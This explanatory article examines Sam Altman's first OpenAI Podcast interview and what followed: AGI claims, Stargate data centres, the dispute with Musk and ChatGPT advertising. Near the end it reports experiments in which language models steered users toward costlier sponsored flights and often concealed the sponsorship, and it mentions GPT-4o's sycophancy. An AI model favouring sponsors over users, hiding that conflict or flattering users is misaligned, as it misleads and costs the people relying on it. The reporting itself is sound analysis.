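# Sam Altman on the First Episode of The OpenAI Podcast (June 2025)

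## The episode and how the press reported it

*The OpenAI Podcast* is an interview show that OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, makes about its own work. It began on 18 June 2025 with a conversation between Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and the host, Andrew Mayne. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast OpenAI Podcast* gives the length as 40 minutes and 23 seconds and lists a one-minute trailer from 13 June. Altman made forecasts, gave assurances about how OpenAI would treat its users, and described how people use ChatGPT.

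Altman co-founded OpenAI. He became a father in February 2025, and the conversation starts with that. Mayne is a writer and technologist who used to work for the company.

ChatGPT runs on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text and produce answers piece by piece. Their false statements, usually called hallucinations, can read as fluently as their true ones. By June 2025 OpenAI offered several models, including GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Models like o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

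The company earned its money from ChatGPT subscriptions and from developers, who pay to build its models into their own products through an API (a connection that lets one program call on another). *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, in the business newsletter Stratechery, describes a similar combination of a growing consumer bundle and an API business. Free users still cost the company money. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"* mentions a leaked business plan in which OpenAI would start earning money from them in 2026, which makes the interview's discussion of advertising more significant.

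### A company interviews its own chief executive

Apple's podcast directory lists OpenAI as the show's creator and copyright holder (OpenAI, 2025). In the show's blurb, OpenAI (2025) describes an account of AI "told by the people closest to the work", and the guest list fits that. Of the twenty episodes up to early June 2026, nineteen had at least one guest from OpenAI. The outsiders were mostly people with a business interest in AI: two executives of the chip company Broadcom, a venture capitalist, and staff from four start-ups. Two college students also took part.

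OpenAI picked the questioner and could decide what to publish, so the episode is good evidence of what Altman was willing to say in public in June 2025 and what the company was happy to publish under its name. It is much weaker evidence on anything he would rather not discuss, because nobody in the room had a reason to press him. TechRadar's *‘My kids will never be smarter than AI’* called the opening question about fatherhood a "softball". Mayne then described a parent who let a child talk to ChatGPT's voice mode about Thomas the Tank Engine, and Altman replied that kids love voice mode. It was the TechRadar column that pointed out that OpenAI's guidelines rule out children under 13.

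Mayne's familiarity with how OpenAI releases models was useful, though, because it took someone with that knowledge to ask whether he would be able to tell GPT-5, the next big model, from a really good GPT-4.5. Altman answered "Not necessarily", as The Decoder reports, which is an awkward admission about such an anticipated product. His less flattering remarks about his own product probably deserve somewhat more weight than the upbeat ones, since nobody was forcing them out of him, but not much more, because a little candour does a chief executive no harm on a friendly show.

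### The forty minutes in order

The chapter list in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what’s next* divides the conversation into ten parts after a one-minute welcome.

**Parenthood (from 1:00).** Altman said he had consulted ChatGPT constantly in the first weeks after his son's birth, and that his children would grow up with AI smarter than they are. He expected some people to form "parasocial relationships" with chatbots, extending a term that normally means a one-sided attachment to someone who does not know you, such as a television star.

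**AGI and superintelligence (4:10).** AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. People don't agree on a test for it, and Altman said the definition changes every year. Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability, which he linked to scientific discovery.

**Operator and Deep Research (7:10).** Both tools are agents, which carry out a task over many steps instead of giving a single reply. Operator uses a web browser on the user's behalf, and Deep Research searches the web and writes a report on what it finds. Mayne thought Operator had become much less likely to fail partway through a task once OpenAI moved it to the o3 model, and he liked the way Deep Research follows one lead to the next. Altman described someone who uses Deep Research to learn quickly about one topic after another. This part of the episode is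 the closest to a product demonstration, and stories of satisfied users reveal little about how often the tools fail. *Sam Altman Just Revealed OpenAI’s Roadmap* (Harvey, 2025) includes a related remark, that Altman had found people "surprisingly willing to wait for a great answer" to a hard problem. This matters commercially because reasoning models and agents are slow.

**GPT-5 and model names (10:30).** Altman said GPT-5 would probably come out that summer and called the existing choice of models a "whole mess". He wanted to return to a simple sequence of GPT-5, then GPT-6, but left open whether an improved GPT-5 should keep its name or become 5.1 and 5.2. The choice is difficult because OpenAI now keeps training its models after release, so a product can change while its name stays the same. Li (2025) also quotes him as saying that his favourite recent ChatGPT feature was probably better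 memory, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations.

**Privacy and the *New York Times* lawsuit (13:40).** The newspaper was suing OpenAI and wanted the company to preserve user data it would otherwise have deleted. Altman objected strongly and argued that conversations with AI need protection.

**Advertising (16:15).** Altman did not rule out advertisements in ChatGPT, but he rejected letting advertisers pay to change its answers. During this discussion, he remarked in passing on how much people trust a technology that hallucinates.

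**Social media (20:30).** Altman complained that social media feeds had favored engagement over what was good for their users. He compared this to OpenAI's own trouble with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than answer accurately. An update to GPT-4o earlier in 2025 had made ChatGPT so agreeable that users complained.

**Stargate (23:25).** Stargate is the project to finance and build data centres that will supply OpenAI with compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. President Trump announced it in January 2025 at a price of $500 billion, and Elon Musk promptly accused OpenAI and its partner SoftBank of not having the money (Fortune, 2025). On the podcast, Altman explained why OpenAI wanted so much compute and accused Musk of using political influence against a Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates. Barchart quotes his remarks about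 Musk at length.

**Future progress and devices (31:30).** Altman joked about building a giant particle accelerator, then wondered whether a good enough AI could settle open questions in high-energy physics using existing data. He also discussed the electricity AI will need and the hope of getting it from advanced nuclear power. He then turned to the hardware OpenAI is developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Altman argued that today's computers were designed for a world without AI. They rely on someone typing at a screen, while a device built around AI could take in its surroundings and use detailed information about its owner's life. He did not describe a specific product. Such a device would collect far more personal information than a chat window does, which is in tension with the plea for privacy he had made about 15 minutes earlier.

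**Final thoughts (38:45).** Altman's advice to a 25-year-old was to learn to use AI tools and to work on resilience, adaptability and creativity. He added that OpenAI would employ more people after reaching AGI than before, each of them far more productive. The third episode, in July, evidently returned to this claim, with a chapter called "Why OpenAI will grow after AGI". The forecast is about one fast-growing company, so it doesn't show what will happen to employment elsewhere. It is also hard to say when the comparison should begin, because there is no agreed test for AGI.

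### What the press picked up

TechCrunch reported the parenting remarks on the day of release. Two days later, Fortune published *OpenAI CEO says his kids will ‘never be smarter than AI’* (Freedman, 2025). The same line ran as a headline in Vietnam on 22 June, in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'* (Ngo, 2025). PC Gamer also covered the remarks, more playfully, in *OpenAI supremo Sam Altman says he 'doesn't know how'*.

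The other main story was GPT-5. The Decoder put the summer release in its headline, and Harvey devoted an eWeek article to the promise of simpler model names. In Argentina, La Nación's *Sam Altman, el CEO de OpenAI, adelantó cuándo estará disponible GPT-5* also began with the release date before moving straight to privacy and infrastructure. MSPoweruser's *Sam Altman Talks GPT-5, AGI, and AI Privacy* listed GPT-5 first among three subjects.

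The aside about trust made headlines for longer, into early July. NDTV's *Don't Trust That Much* and Windows Central's *Sam Altman says people have a high degree of trust in ChatGPT* both led with it. Barchart led with Musk. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has started a new podcast*, a later round-up of the show's first episodes, had no single lead.

Excluding TechCrunch, there are twelve articles. The table sorts eleven of them by the first subject in the headline and compares the result with the time the episode spent on each subject. It omits the round-up, which fits none of the categories.

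| Chapter | Length | Share of episode | Headlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welcome | 1:00 | 2% | 0 |
| Parenthood | 3:10 | 8% | 4 |
| AGI and superintelligence | 3:00 | 7% | 0 |
| Operator and Deep Research | 3:20 | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 and model names | 3:10 | 8% | 4 |
| Privacy and the lawsuit | 2:35 | 6% | 0 |
| Advertising | 4:15 | 11% | 2 (both on trust) |
| Social media | 2:55 | 7% | 0 |
| Stargate | 8:05 | 20% | 1 (on Musk) |
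| Future progress and devices | 7:15 | 18% | 0 |
| Final thoughts | 1:38 | 4% | 0 |

Twelve articles are a small and haphazard sample, and a headline is a crude measure of what an article contains. Windows Central's headline, for instance, is about trust, but most of the article is about parenting. Still, the mismatch between airtime and headlines is too large to be an accident of counting. Parenthood and GPT-5 filled about 16% of the episode and took eight of the twelve headlines, while Stargate and the chapter on devices filled 38% and took one. That one was about a quarrel between two famous men and had little to do with data centres.

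Novelty is probably part of the explanation. Stargate had been public since January and the hardware project had no product to show, while readers needed no background to follow a story about a father who says he does not know how he would have managed a newborn without his own chatbot. Copying also contributed. PC Gamer credits TechCrunch for the parenting remarks, and Windows Central and Ngo both credit Business Insider, so the number of articles overstates how many journalists listened to the episode and judged this to be the most important part.

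The selection also changed what the remarks seemed to mean. NDTV presents the line about trust as a warning to users, but Altman said it while explaining why advertising in ChatGPT would need care. The Decoder described him as sceptical of advertising, while Li reported that he hinted he was open to it. Each description fits part of his answer, but someone who read only one would misjudge how firmly he had committed himself.

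The quotations also differ slightly in wording. Freedman quotes Altman as predicting "somewhat problematic or very problematic" relationships with AI, while TechRadar has the milder "problematic, or somewhat problematic". Two other outlets' versions can settle some of these differences, and in this case Windows Central, like Freedman, quotes him as saying "very".

MSPoweruser's report should be read with more caution. It is the only source for the claim that the episode drew over 1.7 million views in under 24 hours, and it doesn't name the platform. It also quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would not ship GPT-5 until it was ready. That line does not appear in the other reports of his answer, in which he points to the summer. The viewing figure may be right, but without a second source it is not enough to judge how many people heard the interview.

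## What Altman said about AGI, superintelligence and Stargate, and what followed

### GPT-5 came out that summer

Altman correctly forecast a summer release for GPT-5. According to The Decoder, he also said he didn't know exactly when, which may be why MSPoweruser reports that he gave no deadline. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, seven weeks after the episode. The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025) is the transcript of an interview about the model, dated the next day.

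This is weak evidence of foresight, because Altman ran the company that would choose the date. He had been less sure about the names. OpenAI gave its improved versions new numbers, though not quite in the plain sequence he had said he wanted. By July 2026 Altman was talking about GPT-5.6, and by November the company had reached GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Whether AGI has arrived

Altman said that models had already "well surpassed" the definition of AGI that many people would have given five years earlier. He expected more people to conclude each year that AGI had arrived. According to The Decoder, he did not yet think so himself, even with OpenAI's o3 model available.

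He had made a similar case in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, saying that a lot of people would have taken GPT-4 for AGI ten years earlier but now see "a nice little chatbot". This is usually called the AI effect, in which people stop thinking of an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

Altman didn't say whose definition of AGI he had in mind. His claim is plausible for definitions people might have offered informally, such as holding a fluent conversation or passing a hard exam. It fails under OpenAI's own 2018 charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. No model in June 2025 came close to meeting that definition.

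His own use of the term "AGI" has varied too. In January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he called it "a very sloppy term" and preferred OpenAI's five-level scale of progress, while conceding that some people would call all five levels AGI. Hetzner's *Sam Altman says Elon Musk won't abuse his political power* (2025) reports that, in the same interview, Altman said AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly used profit as the main measure of AGI. Profit is easy to check, but a company could meet that measure with a very popular product that has no general intelligence.

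In December 2025 he went further, proposing that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and talk about superintelligence instead, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He said the trouble with AGI was that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter does define it.

In July 2026, Altman was again describing AGI as something still to come. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by 龙, gives a Chinese translation of his interview that month on the podcast *Invest Like The Best*. He says that AGI is very close and that he finds it hard to name things GPT-5.6 cannot do, though he mentions that it cannot keep learning in real time or carry out complex physical tasks on its own. This leaves the opposite impression from his December remark, but it doesn't flatly contradict it, since that remark was a suggestion about vocabulary.

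Other people at OpenAI have been no more consistent. In April 2026, the speakers at an event with Altman argued that public debate about superintelligence had to begin at once because extremely capable models might arrive soon, according to a summary on OpenAI's forum. In August, the company's chief futurist said that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully noticing (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*).

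By the charter's definition, AGI had not arrived by late 2026. Nursing, building, cooking and repair make up a large part of economically valuable work, and AI can't do most of it because of the physical gap that Altman described. He expected robots to have their equivalent of ChatGPT's launch in two to three years. The definition covers only "most" economically valuable work, so whether AI meets it also depends on how well models do office work.

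### Two tests for superintelligence

According to The Decoder, Altman said on the podcast that a system would count as superintelligent if it could make new scientific discoveries independently or significantly enhance human research. He said that no system had reached this milestone yet. Including enhanced human research makes the test much easier to pass. Researchers were already using language models to write code and search the literature in 2025, and Altman gave no figure for how much faster they would have to work for a system to qualify.

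He soon became more optimistic. In September, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that AI discoveries would become "very plausible" in another couple of years. In November, he told an interviewer that GPT-5 was the first model to offer "a glimmer of AI doing new science" (Cowen, 2025, *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman*).

The strongest evidence came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the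 papers came with code that a computer can check.

One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This suggests that the work is more than a recombination of known techniques.

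For most of the problems, the model worked from prompt to proof without human guidance, which is more independence than most doctoral students get. But people had chosen the problems and stated them precisely, and choosing a good problem is a large part of a mathematician's skill. For the famous problems, others had also spent years finding out why the obvious approaches fail. A more fully autonomous system would notice a question nobody had asked and judge that it was worth the effort, and solving set problems, however hard, is not evidence that the model can do this.

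The narrower reading seems fairer to what Altman said. His test was about making discoveries, and a proof of a famous conjecture is a discovery no matter who picked the conjecture. On that reading, a model passed his June 2025 test in October 2026, at least in mathematics, where checking an answer doesn't require a laboratory.

Ten weeks earlier, Altman had said that models still lacked two abilities needed for AGI, and proving theorems requires neither of them. A model could therefore be superintelligent by one of his definitions and fall short of AGI by another. The likeliest explanation for this odd result is that the June test was too narrow. It covered one impressive ability, on the assumption that the others would have arrived by then.

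Altman's December 2025 test is far stricter. Windows Central quotes him as suggesting that a superintelligent system would do a better job as US president, chief executive of a major company or scientist in charge of a very large laboratory "than any person can even with the assistance of AI". The last condition matters most because any improvement in AI also helps the person the system has to beat. A system can therefore pass only once the person adds nothing useful.

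A much easier test than a presidency is enough to answer the question for 2026. In November, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

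The kinds of failure matter more here than the scores. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The head of a large laboratory spends much of the day judging other people's ideas, so these are serious weaknesses for the job Altman described. The tasks came from one organisation, and models may well do better elsewhere. Still, a system that can't match one research group's staff is not close to outdoing the world's best laboratory director. The result also makes it hard to argue from office work alone that models met the charter's definition of AGI.

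### Stargate: the money and the buildings

Altman justified building compute on an unprecedented scale by saying that people wanted more AI than OpenAI could supply. The January 2025 plan was to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion. Musk had charged that the money wasn't there. Altman replied on the podcast that it was, though it wasn't "sitting in a bank account", and that the partners would spend it over several years. Barchart reports that he was not worried about funding.

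The project's development helps explain that answer. At the flagship site in Abilene, Texas, the software company Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In deals like these, other companies put up much of the money and OpenAI pays them over time. This works as long as OpenAI's income grows fast enough to cover the payments.

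Altman seems to have been less relaxed about this in private than he sounded on the podcast, where he said funding was not a concern. In the July 2026 interview, he said that the biggest worry in early 2025, only months before the podcast, had been whether revenue would follow the compute OpenAI was buying. The company had started consumer apps and media projects partly to use the chips if revenue fell short. He called the worry absurd in hindsight because the whole industry's revenue had grown so steeply.

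By 1 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene was running with 824 megawatts of IT power, the electricity that goes to the computers and not to cooling. It put the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion and its computing power at the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips.

The first two buildings took twelve months, faster than any others that the research firm Cleanview has measured. But Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were running, and that Epoch moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November. So capacity roughly quadrupled in the six months after Oracle's post.

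Stewart and Cottier (2026) report in *OpenAI Stargate*, written for Epoch AI, that six more US sites were under construction by April. They project more than 9 gigawatts in total by 2029. OpenAI has since added more projects, including one in Georgia described in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026). Apart from Abilene, the largest site under way in Texas is in neighboring Shackelford County. Altman talked about advanced nuclear power on the podcast, but this campus will run on gas. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports a permit for 620 gas engines.

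| Site | Planned size | Position in 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Running, with 824 MW of IT power in November | Epoch AI, FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* (2026) |

| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | Under construction; 1,400 MW of IT power expected by November 2028 | Epoch AI |
| New Mexico | Computing power of about 5.1 million H100 chips | Under construction; completion expected in late 2028 | Epoch AI |
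| Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio | 1.5 GW together | Under construction; OpenAI has said they could reach this by 2027 | Epoch AI |
| Georgia | 3.2 GW | New project in July, at a cost of $30 billion | Collins |
| SB Energy campus | 10 GW | OpenAI signed the lease in August | Deutscher |

Abilene's cost is about 6% of the $500 billion, with nearly half of the four years gone. Total spending is higher, because the partners have also been paying for sites that are not yet running. FutureSearch expects OpenAI to have about 2.2 gigawatts in operation at the end of 2027, counting everything it uses. If so, most of the 9 gigawatts would have to come online in 2028 or later. In an April report, Epoch judged that there was still enough time to finish by 2029, but warned of difficulties with financing, equipment and local politics. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and the Michigan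 site faces opposition.

Musk was wrong if he meant that nothing would get built. It is still unclear whether the partners can find the full $500 billion.

### How much compute matters

Altman has kept saying that OpenAI needs more computing capacity. At Abilene in September 2025, he said that everything the company was building "still won't be enough to serve even the demand of ChatGPT", Fortune reports. In July 2026 he said that OpenAI had not bet big enough, and that demand for AI is practically unlimited if it is capable and cheap enough. But demand for almost anything useful is enormous at a low enough price. It is harder to know whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres.

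OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan, and Microsoft then took the neighbouring 900-megawatt site. The decision suggests that OpenAI didn't consider every available site worth having, even when compute was short. It doesn't show that demand had weakened, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a different account of what drives progress. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the main driver of recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders tended to assume. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

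Such a training run is small compared with Stargate. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a million of them would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 250,000 seconds, or three days. Real training runs are more complicated than this rough calculation, but clearly nobody needs a site the size of Abilene just to train one model of that kind. The rest of the capacity has to go to experiments, larger models and answering users.

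So the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. When Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* asked for the idea behind OpenAI's run of deals in 2025, Altman began with the aim of building very capable AI. Kaplan's account weakens the case for more compute based on ever larger training runs, but not the case based on demand. Altman had already said in July that OpenAI would want more compute however efficient the algorithms became. Both men also have a stake in the answer, since each runs or helps to run a company spending heavily on its own approach.

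### The dispute with Musk

The one clear mistake Altman admitted to in the episode was thinking that Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, would not "abuse his power in the government to unfairly compete". "I regret to say that I was wrong on that," he said. He called Musk's conduct unfortunate for the country and thanked the Trump administration for standing up to it.

On the podcast Altman was vague about whether he had made the prediction in public, but he had done so at least twice. In December 2024 he told a *New York Times* conference that such behaviour would be un-American and that he didn't think Musk would do it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says it would be ‘profoundly un-American’* (2024). He repeated the prediction to Bloomberg a month later, Hetzner reports. Both times he added that he might be wrong.

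He apparently changed his mind because of a May 2025 dispute over Stargate UAE, a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and several American companies were planning with the Emirati firm G42. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*, Mattioli, Dawsey and Brown reported that Musk warned G42 officials on a call that Trump would not approve the plan unless it included xAI. The Independent's *Musk tried to block massive Trump-backed Mideast AI deal* repeats the *Journal*'s account. CNBC, which had its own source, reported in a story republished by Newsio that the dispute delayed the announcement by several days. The White House's statement to CNBC didn't mention the dispute. The deal went ahead without xAI.

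All of this comes from anonymous sources, although two newsrooms found them. Even if the reports are accurate, Musk may not have used political power. Telling a foreign company what the president will approve is a use of political power only if the speaker can influence the decision, and otherwise it is closer to a bluff. The outcome suggests that Musk had less influence over this decision than he implied. Altman had a strong motive to choose the harsher description because he was fighting Musk in court at the time.

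Musk replied "Scam Altman strikes again" on X within hours of the episode. Some reports then confused the two projects and said Musk had tried to block the $500 billion American plan, but his complaint about that plan had been its funding.

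## What Altman said about advertising and privacy, and what OpenAI did

### From last resort to line of business

Altman said on the podcast that he was not totally against advertising, and that he liked some Instagram ads and had bought things through them. But he said that letting advertisers pay to change ChatGPT's answers would be a "trust-destroying moment". He could imagine ads outside the answer, as long as they were useful and clearly had no effect on what the model wrote. He could also imagine OpenAI collecting a flat fee when a user bought something ChatGPT would have shown anyway.

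Altman had been much less open to advertising in 2024, when he called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI's business (some accounts date the remark to May, others to October). In March 2025 he told Stratechery that OpenAI might take an affiliate fee of about 2% when someone bought a product they had found with Deep Research, but that it would not sell placement.

Altman applied the same idea to hotel bookings in October 2025, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen titled *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, on Conversations with Tyler. He said that taking money to put a worse hotel above a better one would probably be catastrophic for people's relationship with ChatGPT, but that taking the same cut from any hotel they booked was probably fine. He also criticized search advertising, saying that if Google always gave the best answer first, nobody would need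 to buy an ad above it.

OpenAI announced its own ads on 16 January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would never sell user data to advertisers. The promise about answers matched what Altman had said. But ads were not the "last resort" he had called them, because the same announcement described the subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong". By August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) described advertising as "one pillar" of the business.

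### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Two OpenAI help pages explain most of the system: *Ads in ChatGPT*, for users, and *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, for advertisers. It works roughly as follows.

1. The advertiser supplies a headline, a description, an image and a landing page. It adds "context hints" about the conversations the ad might suit, and sets the most it will pay per click or per thousand views. OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 a click.
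2. OpenAI rules out some users and conversations. Ads can appear on the Free plan and on Go, the $8-a-month plan, but not on the dearer plans or in accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to someone under 18. Temporary Chats have no ads, and neither do conversations on sensitive topics such as health and politics.
3. Software looks for matching ads. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and finds ads that lie close by. A language model also interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
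4. The eligible ads compete in what OpenAI calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction.
5. The winning ad appears below the answer with a label. ChatGPT can't see it unless the user chooses to share it and ask about it.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays what it takes to beat the runner-up. Weighting bids by relevance lets a more relevant ad beat one with a higher bid. OpenAI doesn't give its formula, but a common one multiplies the bid by a relevance score. Suppose a hotel chain bids $5 a click and has a relevance score of 0.4, while a guesthouse bids $3 and has a score of 0.8. The guesthouse wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50 a click, the bid at which it would have tied.

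OpenAI's launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), said that the ad most relevant to the chat would come first and did not mention bids. The help page now lists both relevance and advertisers' bids as factors in choosing ads. The bids can therefore affect which ad a user sees, but not what ChatGPT writes.

The system can always use the current chat and the user's language and general location to choose ads. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Turning personalisation off does not remove ads. Free users can remove them by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation, while Go users have to change plans.

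Advertisers get totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and OpenAI says they never get the conversations. The trade site PPC Land reports that OpenAI's privacy policy lets advertisers send OpenAI data on purchases. Advertisers may also add a tracking label to an ad's web address. A company that aims one ad at chats about weddings and another at chats about moving house can then guess which kind of chat a visitor came from, though it can't be certain because context hints don't guarantee where an ad will run.

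### The programme in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The same day, its podcast released *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT*, an interview with Asad Awan, one of the company's ad leads. By the end of August, OpenAI was earning ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by then, so this is at most about a dollar per user per year, and many of those users never see an ad.

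On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and said that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, probably by mistake, since it also reports 63 in September, and 63 plus 26 is 89. Demand has apparently not kept up with the available ad space. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had turned to two outside advertising-technology firms.

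OpenAI said in March that the pilot had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how sensitive those measures are.

The format is already changing. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. According to the user help page, users can also message an advertiser through an ad, and the advertiser sees those messages. In August the company said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, which could mean many things. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment on choosing books, distinguishes a chatbot that lists sponsored products first in neutral language from one that argues for them. OpenAI's current ads do neither inside the answer, but a native format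 could move towards either and still carry a label.

### A hotel at $200 or $300

A user might ask ChatGPT to recommend a hotel when two are suitable, one at $200 and one at $300, and the cheaper one suits the user better.

Altman ruled out paid ranking, under which the $300 hotel might offer OpenAI $20 for the top recommendation. OpenAI would then earn $20 for the worse answer and nothing for the better one, and the user would see the recommendation but not the payment.

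With a separate labelled ad, ChatGPT recommends the $200 hotel and a card for the $300 hotel appears underneath. OpenAI earns perhaps $4 if the user clicks on the card. The user can see that somebody paid for it, which is a big improvement. Some conflict of interest remains, because a user who is happy with the answer has little reason to click on the ad. Altman's complaint about Google therefore still applies, but less strongly.

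A 2% fee earns OpenAI $4 on the cheaper room and $6 on the more expensive one, so even a uniform rate gives OpenAI a reason to recommend the more expensive room. But that room brings in more on average only if the user is more than two-thirds as likely to book it as the cheaper one. If the user has a 60% chance of booking the cheaper room and a 30% chance of booking the more expensive one, the expected fees are $2.40 and $1.80, and the honest recommendation also earns OpenAI more. If the user is a rich traveller who barely looks at the price, recommending the more expensive room earns more.

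A fixed $5 fee per booking would remove the reward for higher prices, though it would still favour hotels that pay it over those that don't. OpenAI faced a similar problem in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a fee. The company said the fee did not influence product results, but when several merchants sold the same item, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout.

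An incentive changes a model's answers only if someone lets it influence the model's instructions or training. This can happen by accident, for instance if someone keeps whichever version of the model led to more bookings.

### Whether models favour sponsors, and whether users notice

A company can easily get most models to favour sponsors by putting the incentive in their instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of conditions and picked the sponsors at random each time.

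Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The average rate was 64% for users who seemed well off and 49% for those who seemed poor. Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest lowered the rate in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the more expensive flight more than 90% of the time.

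In a follow-up closer to the hotel example, Wu and colleagues told the models that the commission was 1%, 10% or 20%. Most models responded more reliably to the user's finances than to the size of the commission. This is mildly reassuring about a 2% fee, at least if the model only knows about the fee. In another test, users asked for a particular unsponsored flight. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, the researchers found no false facts about either flight, but the models left out the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average.

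These results come from one simulated shop, and the wording of a request can matter a lot. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which re-examines the study, reports that a user prompt of about thirty tokens (word fragments) defeats the sponsored recommendations in twelve models, an easy defence for people who already suspect a problem.

Many people won't notice ads in a chatbot's replies. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product placements into its replies and tested it on 179 people. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabelled ads and a third saw ads with a disclosure. Even in the disclosure group, 49.15% (apparently 29 of 59 people) noticed no ads. Participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads, but found the ads manipulative once they learned about them. The disclosure was in a corner of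 the screen, so a label attached directly to an ad might work better.

Both experiments tested sponsorship inside the answer rather than ChatGPT's actual ads, and OpenAI says it avoids that design. They show that the models can't be relied on to resist a sponsor, so the separation between ads and answers has to come from how the company builds the system.

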